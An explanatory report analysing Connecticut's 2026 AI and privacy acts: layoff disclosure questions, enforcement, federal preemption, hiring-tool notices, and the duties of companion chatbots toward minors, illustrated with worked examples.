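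The academy is meant to fill this gap with courses and videos on when AI is appropriate in a classroom, how to use it and how to teach it. The academy must consult teachers' unions when developing these materials. Section 17 doesn't require teachers to take the courses or districts to pay for the time, so teachers already interested in AI will probably enroll first.

Yale, Quinnipiac and Central Connecticut State are among the colleges already creating AI majors, certificates or graduate degrees, according to Government Technology.

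### The workforce study and the talent programs

The University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy must report by January 1, 2027, on how AI is affecting the state's workforce. It must examine entry-level jobs in particular, and the effects on women and groups underrepresented in the workforce. It must also plan for several levels of AI adoption, recommend changes to training programs, and work out how the state could track job losses caused by AI.

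The institute had about seven months to prepare its report, and the state began asking its new question about layoffs only three months before the report is due. The institute can suggest how to improve the question but won't have many answers to analyze.

Section 24 changes the work of the Technology Talent and Innovation Fund Advisory Committee, which helps expand the state's supply of technology workers. By July 1, 2027, the committee must work with colleges and other training providers on AI programs, in subjects such as writing prompts and using AI in a small business. The act also deletes the committee's goal of at least doubling the number of software developers and other technology workers in shortage fields by January 1, 2026. Without a new numerical target, it will be harder to judge whether the programs succeed. State law allows up to $10 million for the committee's costs from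 July 2023 onward.

Section 31 requires the Office of Higher Education to use its existing funds to bring together most of the state's colleges and universities. They are to hold quarterly meetings with industry and a yearly research symposium, match students with companies' AI projects, and plan shared access to powerful computers. In a yearly public competition, entrants will use AI to try to solve problems that state agencies have identified.

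State leaders have been promoting such partnerships. In October they highlighted the Tech Talent Accelerator, which connects colleges with businesses (Lockhart, 2026, *CT leaders tout efforts to train workforce in AI*). Lockhart had earlier reported that business leaders hope AI will greatly increase productivity, while workers are worried (Lockhart, 2026, *CT redoubles efforts to equip workforce for AI economy*).

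### The new question about layoffs

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, or WARN Act, generally applies to companies with at least 100 employees. They must give 60 days' notice before closing a site or unit if 50 or more people will lose their jobs. They must also give notice before laying off 500 or more people, or 50 or more if those people make up at least a third of the workforce at one site. One copy goes to the state.

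Section 26 of the AI act applies to every employer that sends Connecticut a WARN notice, so a company has to answer the question about technology even if its layoffs have nothing to do with it. Workforce Bulletin's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI* describes the duty in the same broad way. This may be the first time the state has required these employers to answer a question about the cause of a layoff. The earlier instructions in the Connecticut Department of Labor's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)* asked for the location, the dates, the number of workers and people to contact, but not for a reason.

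The employer has to give its answer to the department, not to the workers. The act lets the Labor Commissioner decide what form the answer takes. If the employer includes it in the WARN notice, workers could probably read it, because the department links to a public library of these notices on its *Connecticut Labor Market Information* page. They might never see an answer given on a separate form.

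Section 26 sets no penalty for a false or missing answer. The federal penalties are for failing to give proper notice and don't cover Connecticut's extra question. The commissioner might be able to strengthen the rule by printing a warning on the form, because Connecticut makes it a crime to lie deliberately on certain official forms that carry one.

### A layoff with several causes

Suppose a company that processes insurance claims employs 420 people in Hartford and plans to lay off 150 of them in February 2027. That is more than a third of the site's workforce, so the company must file a WARN notice. The job losses have several causes:

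- 70 people handled claims for a client that has ended its contract and now uses its own AI
- 45 do work that the company is moving to Texas
- 25 sorted claim forms, which the company's new AI software now does
- 10 supervised people in the other groups.

The accurate answer is yes, because the company's own AI replaced at least 25 people. Under the act, the question is whether the layoffs "are related to" the company's use of AI, and AI doesn't have to be the main cause. The company's lawyers would therefore have a weak case if they argued for no because most of the layoffs came from the lost contract and the move.

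The state would learn very little from a simple yes. If a newspaper added all 150 people to its count of jobs lost to AI, it would report six times as many as the company's software replaced. Counting only 25 would leave out the 70 people who lost their work to the client's AI. The act is ambiguous about whether the company has to consider those 70. The question in the act is about "the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change", so the client's AI counts if "another technological change" can be one made by someone else.

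The answer also wouldn't distinguish AI from other technology. A company that replaced a paper filing system would give the same yes.

If the company had laid off only the 25 form sorters, it wouldn't have needed to file a notice, unless other cuts around the same time brought the total high enough. The question also doesn't cover people a company decides not to hire. If the company had stopped recruiting trainees a year earlier because it expected the software to do their work, no notice would record it.

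The commissioner could make the answers much more useful by adding separate boxes for AI and other technology and a space for the number of jobs. Employers might object that the act requires them to disclose only "whether" there is a connection. Making that space optional would avoid the dispute, but many companies would leave it blank.

### New York's unticked boxes

New York has asked a similar question since March 2025. Employers filing a layoff notice can tick a box saying that "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and must then name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) noted that these companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all discussed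 adopting AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported on December 3, 2026 that still no notice had cited AI.

It seems unlikely that AI caused none of these layoffs. If AI had played some part in only one in 20 of the companies' layoffs, and every company had answered honestly, the chance that none of the 160 would tick the box would be 0.95 to the 160th power, or less than 1 in 3,000.

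AI's part appears much larger in other figures. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts across the country, found that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier, according to Giella. That was 21 percent of all cuts. These figures may overstate AI's role, because a company may prefer to tell investors that it is replacing staff with AI than that its sales are falling. It has the opposite incentive when it files a form with a labor department, so the true number of jobs lost to AI probably lies between the two counts.

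The form may be part of the problem. New York didn't amend its statute, so employers may think the question is optional, as National Law Review points out. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether to tick the box if automation was only one of several causes. When Governor Hochul proposed the question, Littler, a law firm that represents employers, warned that it came with no guidance.

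Connecticut has fixed some of these faults. Its question is part of a statute, it uses the word "shall", and the act defines AI. Employers must also answer yes or no, and a manager may be more reluctant to write a false no than to leave a box empty. Connecticut still doesn't explain how to treat layoffs with mixed causes. Its question also reaches fewer employers than New York's, because it depends on the federal thresholds. New York's layoff law starts at 50 employees, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*.

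### Connecticut's first notices

*Cannondale to close HQ in Wilton, lay off 143* (Larkin, 2026) reports that the bicycle maker's Dutch parent told the Labor Department in October that it would close Cannondale's Wilton headquarters, cutting 143 jobs. The company is moving its North American operations to the West Coast. S&S Worldwide, which sells arts and crafts supplies, announced 70 job cuts in Colchester. According to WLAD's *Two Connecticut Companies Announce More Than 200 Job Cuts*, Cannondale's parent described its closure as part of a global restructuring, and S&S cited business circumstances. These explanations don't reveal how either company answered the state's question, if it had to, because both a restructuring and "business circumstances" could include automation.

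Connecticut probably won't collect many answers in any case. *WARN Act Layoffs in Connecticut*, an undated count by the private tracker WARN Firehose, lists eight notices for 2026. They covered 1,970 workers, about half of them at a Macy's warehouse in Cheshire. If notices are that rare, a yes or no from one large employer could greatly change the state's yearly total.

### What unions and employers want

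Unions generally want employers to report more. In August, labor leaders in Rochester joined State Senator Michelle Hinchey to urge Hochul to sign the AI Labor Information Act, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) explained that the bill would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices. These reports could capture the small layoffs and unfilled jobs that WARN notices miss.

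California's labor federation sponsored Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30. From July 2027, employers in the state must give additional information when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, and the state must publish a summary every quarter. The law doesn't change the penalties or the size of layoff that requires a notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, called the law and three other new ones a way to "put guardrails on AI at work". Connecticut's act doesn't require a public summary, but it gives labor organizations two of the 16 voting seats on its AI working group.

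Employers' lawyers are more concerned about unclear rules. Littler described New York's question as one more requirement in an already complex notice. Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney who runs Guardian HR, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". He wants a national standard. A bill in Congress from Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would provide one. It would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which would publish the results.

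## Enforcement, private lawsuits and federal opposition

People protected by these laws usually can't sue a company for violating them. Most sections of the two acts make a violation an unfair or deceptive trade practice under the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), the state's general law against dishonest business conduct, and leave enforcement to the Attorney General. Discrimination by hiring tools is the clearest exception. The wording of two sets of rules about minors could also allow private lawsuits.

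| Rules | Public enforcer | Can an individual sue? | Chance to fix a violation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTDPA, including location data and facial recognition | Attorney General | No | If the Attorney General offers it |
| Data brokers | Department of Consumer Protection | No provision for it | None |
| Genetic testing companies' duties, streaming advertisements | Attorney General | No | None |
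| AI companions: safety rules for all users | Attorney General | No | None |
| AI companions: extra rules for minors | Attorney General | Disputed | None |
| Hiring tools: notices | Attorney General | No | 60 days, if offered, for violations through 2027 |
| Hiring tools: discrimination | Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities | Yes | None |
| Labels in AI-made content | Attorney General | No | None |
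| AI safety whistleblowers | Attorney General | Sometimes, under an older law | None |
| Minors' social media feeds | Attorney General | Apparently, for a financial loss | None |

### From a complaint to court

If a weather app sells its users' precise locations and one of them complains to the Attorney General, his office would normally start by asking the company for information. If the company refuses, the office can demand documents and testimony. If it finds a violation, it can negotiate an *assurance of voluntary compliance*, a signed agreement in which the company promises to change its conduct and usually pays the state. If the office and the company can't agree, the Attorney General can sue in state Superior Court.

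Under CUTPA, the court can order the company to stop and to repay customers. It can also impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each willful violation, which includes conduct that the company should have known was illegal. The penalty for disobeying the court's order is up to $25,000 per violation. If the app sold the locations of 2,000 residents and the court counted each resident as a separate willful violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 million, though a judge could set a much lower one. The user who complained might get nothing, because the penalty goes to the state.

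The penalty in the AI act's whistleblower section is much smaller, at up to $1,000 per violation. The section covers developers of the largest AI models, some with revenues above $500 million, so the penalty alone will hardly deter them. Court orders may matter more. Under the section as enacted, an order against a developer stays in force during an appeal, and a developer that loses must pay the state's legal costs. An employee fired for reporting a legal violation to a public body may also be able to sue under Connecticut's older whistleblower law, though that law is less help to someone who raised a danger only inside the company.

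Someone who believes a hiring tool discriminated against them can complain to the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, and can usually go to court once the commission releases the case. The Department of Consumer Protection regulates data brokers and must hold a hearing before it imposes daily fines on them.

### Time to fix a violation

From July 2023, when the CTDPA took effect, through December 31, 2024, the Attorney General had to give companies 60 days to fix any violation he thought they could fix. He can still offer that time, and the CTDPA lists factors for him to consider, such as the company's size, the number of violations and the likelihood of harm to the public. He might offer it to a shop that puts its facial recognition sign at the wrong door, but probably not to an app that knowingly sells location data.

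The AI act has a similar option for hiring tools. For violations on or before December 31, 2027, the Attorney General may issue a notice and allow 60 days for a cure. Employers have to give notice only for tools they deploy on or after October 1, 2027, so in practice the option covers about three months of violations. It is unclear what a cure would involve, because an employer has to tell an applicant about the tool before making a decision, and a notice sent after a rejection is too late. The Attorney General could reasonably ask the employer to reconsider the application, though the act doesn't mention this.

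### Can parents sue over a chatbot?

Section 6 of the AI act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, forbids companies from offering AI companions to minors unless they take measures against harms such as encouraging self-harm or simulating romance. A violation is an unfair trade practice "enforced solely by the Attorney General".

Sections 1 and 5, as enacted in May, contain the same phrase and add two sentences that Section 6 lacks. One blocks lawsuits under the part of CUTPA that lets people sue when an unfair practice costs them money or property. The other rules out any private right of action based on the section.

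Law firms disagree about the result. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) told clients that the act allows private suits over minors' use of AI companions, but later in the same article said that the Attorney General has exclusive authority over those rules. Sidley wrote that the law has no private right of action and did not discuss the difference in wording. Both firms also describe provisions missing from the enacted text. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a duty to explain rejections based on hiring tools, and Sidley quotes a ban on companions that put agreeing with a child ahead of accuracy. The firms may have been working partly from earlier drafts, so neither article is strong evidence of what section 6 means.

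A parent's lawyer would argue that the legislature knew how to bar private suits and chose not to here. If "solely" were enough to bar them, the two extra sentences in section 5 would be unnecessary, and courts try to avoid readings that make words unnecessary. CUTPA normally divides public enforcement between the Attorney General and the Commissioner of Consumer Protection, so the lawyer could also argue that "solely" excludes only the commissioner.

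The company would answer that a private lawsuit is a way of enforcing the law, so "solely by the Attorney General" excludes it. It could add that the legislature had little reason to allow suits under section 6 but not section 5, since section 5 contains the suicide protocol, which protects both children and adults. The omission looks more like a drafting mistake than a deliberate choice. A court would probably side with the company, because "solely" is in section 6 itself and the parent's best evidence is in other sections. But the parent's argument is good enough that companies can expect someone to try it.

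Parents who got past this obstacle would still have to show a loss of money or property, which might include a paid subscription. In *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms* (2019), the Connecticut Supreme Court allowed families to seek damages under CUTPA for deaths they blamed on illegal advertising, so a family might also be able to claim for physical harm. A successful plaintiff can recover damages and possibly punitive damages and legal fees. Even if section 6 allows no private suits, it doesn't stop families from suing a chatbot company on other grounds, such as negligence.

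The case for private suits is stronger under the social media rules, though these have attracted less attention. Section 39's only enforcement provision makes a violation an unfair trade practice. It does not bar private suits or reserve enforcement to the Attorney General. Sidley's statement is literally correct, because the section creates no right to sue, but CUTPA already provides one. From 2028, a parent who pays for a teenager's subscription to a video app could apparently sue if the app ignored the limits on personalized feeds. Most teenagers use these apps for free, so many families would have trouble proving a financial loss.

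### The Attorney General's record

Attorney General Tong's office has mostly relied on warnings and negotiated settlements under the CTDPA. Its 2025 enforcement report records almost 70 new complaints since the previous report. The office has sent five rounds of letters about defective privacy notices and several more about cookie banners that make it harder to refuse tracking than to accept it. It wants any banner that has a button for accepting all cookies to include an equally easy button for rejecting them.

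The first CTDPA settlement was with TicketNetwork, an online ticket marketplace. In November 2023, the office told the company that its privacy notice was unreadable and left out important rights, and that some of its tools for making requests didn't work. TicketNetwork had 60 days to fix these problems but took until December 2024. It paid $85,000 and agreed to review its notice every year and report on the requests it receives.

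Data breaches take up much more of the office's time. Companies reported more than 1,830 breaches in 2025, compared with about 800 in 2019, and the office reviews every one. It sent 63 warning letters about late notices. State law gives companies at most 60 days after discovering a breach, and the office starts counting when a company notices suspicious activity, not when it finishes investigating. The Connecticut Attorney General reported these breach settlements in 2025, all under laws older than the 2026 acts:

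| Company | Connecticut residents affected | Paid to Connecticut | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni Healthcare | 330 | $105,000 | $318 |
| Fresenius Medical Care | 9,483 | $116,085 | $12 |
| Illuminate Education | About 27,000 students | $150,000 | About $6 |
| WebTPA | 49,855 | $200,000 | $4 |
| PharMerica and its parent | 105,057 | $200,000 | $2 |

Omni paid by far the most per resident because it took more than 14 months to report a ransomware attack. These settlements and TicketNetwork's payment totaled about $856,000. That is a small sum for large companies, but the required security improvements may have cost some of them more than the payments did.

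The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General was also investigating how messaging platforms, gaming sites and chatbots protect minors, according to Bloomberg Law. The office's *Attorney General Tong Releases Updated Report on Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2026) mentions these investigations in its headline.

Connecticut's attorney general was the first state attorney general to set up a separate privacy section. That section must now handle breaches, older privacy laws, lawsuits with other states and most of the new rules. The AI act adds one technology fellow, whom the Attorney General must appoint with a nonprofit partner and pay for within existing funds. The fellow will help the office understand AI and cybersecurity until the pilot program ends in June 2029. One expert could help when a company claims that a safeguard is technically impossible, but the office will still have to choose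 its cases carefully.

### Since October 1

No state settlement or lawsuit under the October rules appears to have become public by early December. That isn't surprising after two months, since the TicketNetwork case took much longer.

However, Spokeo and other people-search companies have already sued the Attorney General over the new rules' right to delete online profiles, in the case that Law360 reported. The headline of CT Mirror's *Data privacy lawsuit, subsidies for childcare staff* (2026), published on October 2, probably refers to this suit. Because only the Attorney General can enforce the CTDPA, a court order against him would be enough to stop the state from applying the challenged right to those companies. The social media rules could be harder to block this way, since an order against the Attorney General wouldn't directly bind parents who sued on their own.

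Tong has also pursued cases that don't depend on the new rules. New York and Connecticut obtained $2.7 million from a pediatric health network and its technology manager over a 2024 breach, according to Law360's *NY, Conn. Secure $2.7M Deal Over Health Network Data Breach*. Tong also opposed a plan by the bankrupt chatbot company Character.AI to auction users' private chats. Greenwich Free Press' *Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan to Auction off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* reported that the sale covered 21 million users' conversations and did not require the buyer to protect them. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction and that user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. The AI act would not have prevented the sale even if its companion rules had been in force, because those rules govern how a chatbot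 behaves, not who may own its records.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money. Connecticut's share of the main broadband program is about $144 million, but the state could lose only what is left after it pays for building networks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine listed Connecticut among the states that have passed AI laws despite the order.

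An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal law *preempts*, or overrides, state law only if Congress passes a statute or an agency issues a valid regulation under one. Congress has been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that unduly burden AI. In April, House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill that would override state laws on the same subjects. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

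The Justice Department has had more effect in court. In April 2026, it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, arguing that the law's rules on algorithmic discrimination violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislature replaced the law soon afterward. Connecticut is less open to that argument because Maroney dropped similar duties from his bill in 2025. The remaining rule is that using a hiring tool is no defense to an ordinary discrimination complaint.

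The parts of the AI act that regulate developers are the most vulnerable to federal opposition. The White House wants states to stay out of how companies develop AI, and Connecticut's whistleblower protections and labeling rule apply directly to developers. A new federal statute could easily override both. Without one, the Justice Department could argue that Connecticut is burdening interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California pork law that affected how farmers in other states raise pigs.

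The companion rules for minors are safer from preemption, since Trump's order told his advisers not to propose overriding state child safety laws. The order made the same exception for states' own use of AI, which should protect Connecticut's rules on what its agencies buy. The hiring notices face an intermediate risk, because they regulate employers rather than developers, but a broad federal law on AI could still cover them.

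The order poses little threat to the 2026 privacy act because most of that act doesn't regulate AI. A federal privacy law like the SECURE Data Act is a larger risk, since it could weaken the ban on selling location data and the new deletion rights even if Congress didn't preempt any state AI laws. The social media rules are open to the same First Amendment challenges that similar laws face. They also overlap with the federal children's privacy law, which already preempts inconsistent state rules for children under 13. The legislature tried to avoid that conflict by disclaiming any liability inconsistent with the federal law.

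### Should Washington override the states?

Supporters of preemption argue that AI companies sell the same product everywhere and can't sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. Large developers can afford lawyers in every state, but a startup might avoid some states. Supporters also say that slowing American companies would help China. The first argument is most persuasive for the largest models, because a company can't train a separate version for Connecticut. It is much weaker for a notice to a job applicant in Hartford, which an employer can add without changing its software.

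Opponents reply that Congress would be removing protections without replacing them. The Connecticut Attorney General said in his September notice that "Trump's Washington is unable and unwilling" to do this work, leaving it to the states. States can also act faster and try different approaches, though companies bear the cost while they do.

Much of the disagreement would disappear if Congress passed strong rules of its own. Congress could also set minimum standards and let states go further, as it did in 1999 for banks' handling of customer data. Consumer advocates generally prefer this approach, but many companies don't because they would still have to check each state's law.

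## How the privacy rules and the AI act apply to the same company

The Connecticut Data Privacy Act (CTDPA) regulates what personal data companies collect and what they do with it. The AI act mostly regulates how AI systems behave and what companies disclose about them. Many companies have to follow both, such as a grocery chain that screens job applicants with software or a company that sells a chatbot by subscription.

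### A grocery chain that scores job applicants

Suppose a grocery chain receives 1,000 applications a month for jobs in its Connecticut stores. Its software reads each application, asks the applicant a few questions by chat and produces a score from 0 to 100. Managers rarely interview anyone who scores below 60. Ruth, who is 58 and has 20 years' experience as a cashier, scores 47 and gets no interview.

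The software is a hiring tool under section 7 of the AI act. The section covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or ranking, that is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. An output is a substantial factor if it meaningfully alters the outcome. Employment decisions include hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and selection for training. A spreadsheet is covered if its formula decides who gets an interview, but not if it only lists applicants.

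The act excludes decisions about scheduling, workplace safety and productivity monitoring. The chain can therefore use software to cut a cashier from 35 hours a week to 15 without telling her about the software. If it fires a warehouse worker because of a low speed score, it might claim that this decision also concerned productivity monitoring, but that argument is weak because the act expressly covers dismissals.

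If the chain deploys the tool on or after October 1, 2027, it must give Ruth a written notice before it decides on her application. The notice must include:

- the fact that the chain uses a hiring tool, and the tool's trade name
- the tool's purpose and the kind of decision involved
- the categories of personal data it will analyze, and how it will assess them
- the sources of those data
- contact information for the chain.

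The chain must also tell Ruth in plain language that she is chatting with a hiring tool, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person. The software's developer must give the chain the information it needs for both disclosures if the developer marketed, sold or configured the product to influence employment decisions. The developer can agree by contract to give the notices itself. Either company may withhold trade secrets, but it must say that it is withholding something and why.

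The notice doesn't have to include Ruth's score or the reason for it. She can't refuse the software or demand that a person review her application. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes the rule as a heads-up and notes that, unlike some other states' rules, it requires no bias audit or risk assessment.

The act doesn't make clear whether the chain must give notices for a tool it already uses. It defines "deploy" as putting a tool into use, so a chain that started using its software in 2026 could argue that it will never deploy that software after October 2027. But the notice rule applies to an employer that deploys a tool "to generate any output" for a decision about an applicant, so each new score could count as a deployment. The second reading makes more sense, since the first would let employers avoid the rule indefinitely by keeping old software. A major new version might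 count as a new deployment under either reading.

The definition of a substantial factor also creates a practical problem. The chain can't know whether a score will alter the outcome until a manager decides, but it must send the notice before then. The safest solution is to notify every applicant the software scores.

### Discrimination and bias testing

Suppose 200 of the month's applicants are over 50, and the software gives 30 of them, or 15 percent, a score of at least 60. It scores 320 of the 800 younger applicants, or 40 percent, that high. The older group's success rate is 37.5 percent of the younger group's. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 80 percent is a warning sign.

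Ruth can bring an age discrimination complaint without waiting for the notice rules. Under sections 13 and 14, in effect since October 1, 2026, an employer's use of a hiring tool is no defense to such a complaint. The rule probably changed little, because employers were already responsible for the methods they chose. It does stop the chain from arguing that it can't have discriminated because a computer produced the scores.

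The same sections allow the state's human rights commission or a court to consider evidence of bias testing, including how good, recent and broad the tests were, their results, and how the employer responded. If the chain found the gap last spring and corrected the software, it has evidence of good faith, but if it kept using the same scores, Ruth has a stronger case.

The CTDPA expressly makes a lack of testing relevant to claims that a company's data processing discriminated against consumers. The AI act's employment provisions mention only evidence of testing. Ruth's lawyer can probably still point out that the chain never tested its software, but the chain could reply that the legislature chose not to make this relevant in employment cases. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the law strongly encourages testing without requiring it.

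Another part of Connecticut's employment law makes age bias harder to test for, because employers generally may not ask for an applicant's age, date of birth or graduation dates on an initial application. The chain may therefore not know which applicants are over 50. It could submit pairs of invented applications that are identical except for signs of age, such as a first job in 1988 in one and in 2018 in the other. The software might also infer age from dates that applicants voluntarily put on their résumés. The chain could set the software to ignore those dates and then repeat the test.

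### Do job applicants have privacy rights?

If a landlord's software had rejected Ruth's application for an apartment, she could have used the CTDPA's profiling rights to ask why. She probably has no right to an explanation from the grocery chain, even though the same law counts decisions about "any employment opportunity" as significant.

Two provisions limit a job applicant's protection under the CTDPA. The act's definition of a consumer excludes someone acting in an employment context. A separate exemption, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Data Privacy and Security* (2026), covers data that a company processes in the course of someone "applying to" it, to the extent that the company collects and uses the data in that context. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, also says that the CTDPA doesn't protect job applicants.

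The 2026 privacy bill's statement of purpose, published by the Connecticut General Assembly, included "eliminating the entity-level exemption for certain processing decisions concerning employment". An entity-level exemption excuses a whole organization, such as a nonprofit or a university, rather than particular data. Removing it would have brought more employers under the CTDPA for some decisions. The enacted privacy act does not change the exemptions, and it repeats the definition that excludes people in an employment context.

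The words "employment opportunity" may still have some effect. A job website that decides which openings to show deals with people who haven't applied for anything yet. If it hides management jobs from a user because its software predicts that she will soon retire, she could reasonably argue that she is still a consumer and that the site has denied her an opportunity. The site would answer that only the employer can provide or deny a job.

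The CTDPA could also protect Ruth if the chain used data from outside her application. Suppose she has had the chain's loyalty card for years, and the hiring software uses her purchases to predict how reliable she will be. The exemption covers only data that the chain both collected and used in the employment context, and it collected her purchase data when she was a shopper. Choosing cashiers is also a new purpose that shoppers wouldn't expect, so the chain would need Ruth's consent. The chain could argue that she stopped being a consumer when she applied, but then the exemption's limit on where the data came from would have very little effect.

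The AI act uses the CTDPA's definition of *personal data*, which covers data about any identifiable individual, but doesn't adopt the CTDPA's exemption for applicants' data. A résumé therefore counts as personal data under the AI act's notice rule, even though the CTDPA exempts it.

The borrowed definition of personal data excludes publicly available information, so a recruiter could use software to rank people from public profiles alone, and it wouldn't count as a hiring tool under the act. But if the chain's software combines Ruth's résumé with her public posts, the result is personal data and the notice rule applies.

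### A subscription chatbot

Suppose a company sells a chatbot for $15 a month. The chatbot remembers earlier conversations and can talk aloud and make pictures. About 1.4 million people use it each month, mostly adults but also some teenagers.

Section 1 of the AI act, as enacted in May, requires the company to give Connecticut residents a written notice of key terms before it sells them a subscription. In the notice, the company must disclose any limits on use, including limits it may impose because of a customer's conduct. It must also state whether it can restrict access or reduce the quality or quantity of any feature at its discretion. The customer must then accept the terms in writing. For renewals, the company has to disclose only limits and powers that are new or changed.

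If the company plans to allow 200 messages a day and later cuts this to 100, the notice may not help customers much, because a company that disclosed its power to reduce the allowance can do so in the middle of the month. The rule helps customers compare products before they pay, but it doesn't guarantee what they will get.

The section defines AI technology very broadly, as any product that "uses or incorporates" AI, and the act's definition of AI includes systems that generate recommendations. On a literal reading, a music service that recommends songs would have to give the notice too. It is also unclear whether customers on monthly plans must accept the terms again at each renewal when nothing has changed. Public Act 26-100, the clean-up act, replaced this section, so sellers need to check the new wording rather than the May version.

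### Which chatbots are companions?

From January 1, 2027, the company must also follow the rules on AI companions for its chatbot. Section 4 defines an AI companion as AI that people use through ordinary language, that gives adaptive, human-like responses and that can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The definition doesn't depend on marketing, so a general assistant that remembers its users could be a companion even if the company calls it a productivity tool.

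The list of exclusions is long, but most are narrow. They cover customer-service bots that companies don't market as companions, game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-activated speakers that are unlikely to create emotional attachment. They also cover some educational and health care tools, as well as tools for one narrow task, unless their main function is to discuss mental health.

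The definition also excludes a supplier to the extent that it doesn't "solely determine" how its model reaches users, so if the chatbot company licenses its language model from a larger developer, the duties fall on the chatbot company. A company whose users design their own characters might claim the same exclusion, since it doesn't decide every use alone. A court would probably reject that claim, because accepting it would exempt some of the products that the rules most clearly target.

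### Duties to every user

Under section 5, the company must have a protocol that uses "evidence-based methods" to detect clear signs of a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. The protocol must also prevent the chatbot from encouraging any of these acts. If a user expresses such a risk, the chatbot must refer them to suitable help, including the 988 suicide prevention line. If the user expresses such a risk again, the chatbot must refer them to mental health services in line with clinical best practice. The company must publish the protocol on its website.

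The act doesn't define evidence-based methods or clinical best practice. The Future of Privacy Forum expects companies to have questions about which detection tools and clinical advice will be enough. Publishing the protocols should help a little, because outside experts can then compare them.

The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must also show a notice that it is AI. The notice can stay on the screen throughout, or it can appear at the start of the day's first conversation and then every three hours for adults or every hour for minors. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that companies may use the one-hour interval for everyone, in which case they would not need to sort users by age for this purpose.

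### A teenager's conversation

Eli, who is 16, subscribes with his mother's card and enters no date of birth. One evening in January 2027 he asks for help with a chemistry assignment, mentions that he is a high school sophomore, and later types that he should go to bed.

Section 6 applies if the company knows or "has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. Eli's message probably gives it a reason, although the act doesn't say how closely a company must examine conversations. For users like him, the company must take measures that meet or exceed industry standards to prevent the chatbot from:

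- encouraging self-harm, violence, disordered eating or illegal use of alcohol or drugs
- taking part in romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction
- discouraging him from seeking help from a professional or a suitable adult
- offering mental health services, unless it is designed for them and meets several conditions
- using manipulative techniques to keep him talking.

The manipulative techniques include excessive praise, encouraging secrets from parents, and telling a user that he must buy something to keep the relationship going. The chatbot also may not simulate loneliness or guilt when Eli tries to leave. It can wish him good night, but it shouldn't produce "I'll be so lonely without you," which would be allowed in a conversation with an adult. The company must give minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings.

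The duty is to take good enough measures, so one bad reply doesn't prove a violation. Whether measures are good enough depends largely on what counts as an industry standard. If most companies do little, a company could claim to meet the standard by doing little too. The act names no body to set a higher standard.

Some of this may already be illegal under the CTDPA's ban on design features that prolong minors' use. A chatbot designed to make teenagers feel guilty about leaving appears to violate that ban, so the company would be unwise to assume it can keep such a feature until January.

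The two laws set different tests for what a company must know. The CTDPA's rules on minors apply only if the company actually knows that a user is a minor or willfully disregards it, which is harder to prove than the AI act's "reason to believe." In practice the difference may not last long, because once the company marks Eli's account as probably a minor's to comply with the AI act, it will struggle to claim under the CTDPA that it didn't know.

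### What the company may do with the conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, religion and sex lives. All of this is sensitive data, so the CTDPA requires the company to get users' consent before processing it.

The suicide protocol seems to conflict with this rule. To detect suicide risk, the company has to analyze conversations for signs of a mental health crisis, and the results are sensitive data about a user's health. The company must run the protocol even if a user refuses consent. The CTDPA resolves most of this conflict with exceptions for complying with other legal rules and for urgent steps to protect someone's life. These exceptions cover only what is reasonably necessary, so the company can use an alert to refer someone to help but not to choose advertisements for sleeping pills.

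The company generally may process a known minor's personal data only as far as reasonably necessary to provide the service, and only for as long as that takes. A teenager's consent doesn't change this. The company can store the fact that Eli is studying chemistry if he wants the chatbot's help again next week. Training its next model on his conversations is harder to justify, though the company could try to rely on the CTDPA's exception for internal research. Its privacy notice must disclose any such training.

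If the chatbot uses its memory feature to analyze users' interests or behavior, it is profiling them. A service that profiles known minors must also write an impact assessment, even if it makes no major decisions about them. If the assessment finds a heightened risk of harm, the company needs a plan to reduce it, which the Attorney General can demand within 90 days. The company could use much of the same work, such as tests of how the chatbot responds when a teenager tries to leave, to comply with section 6.

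### Checking age while limiting data

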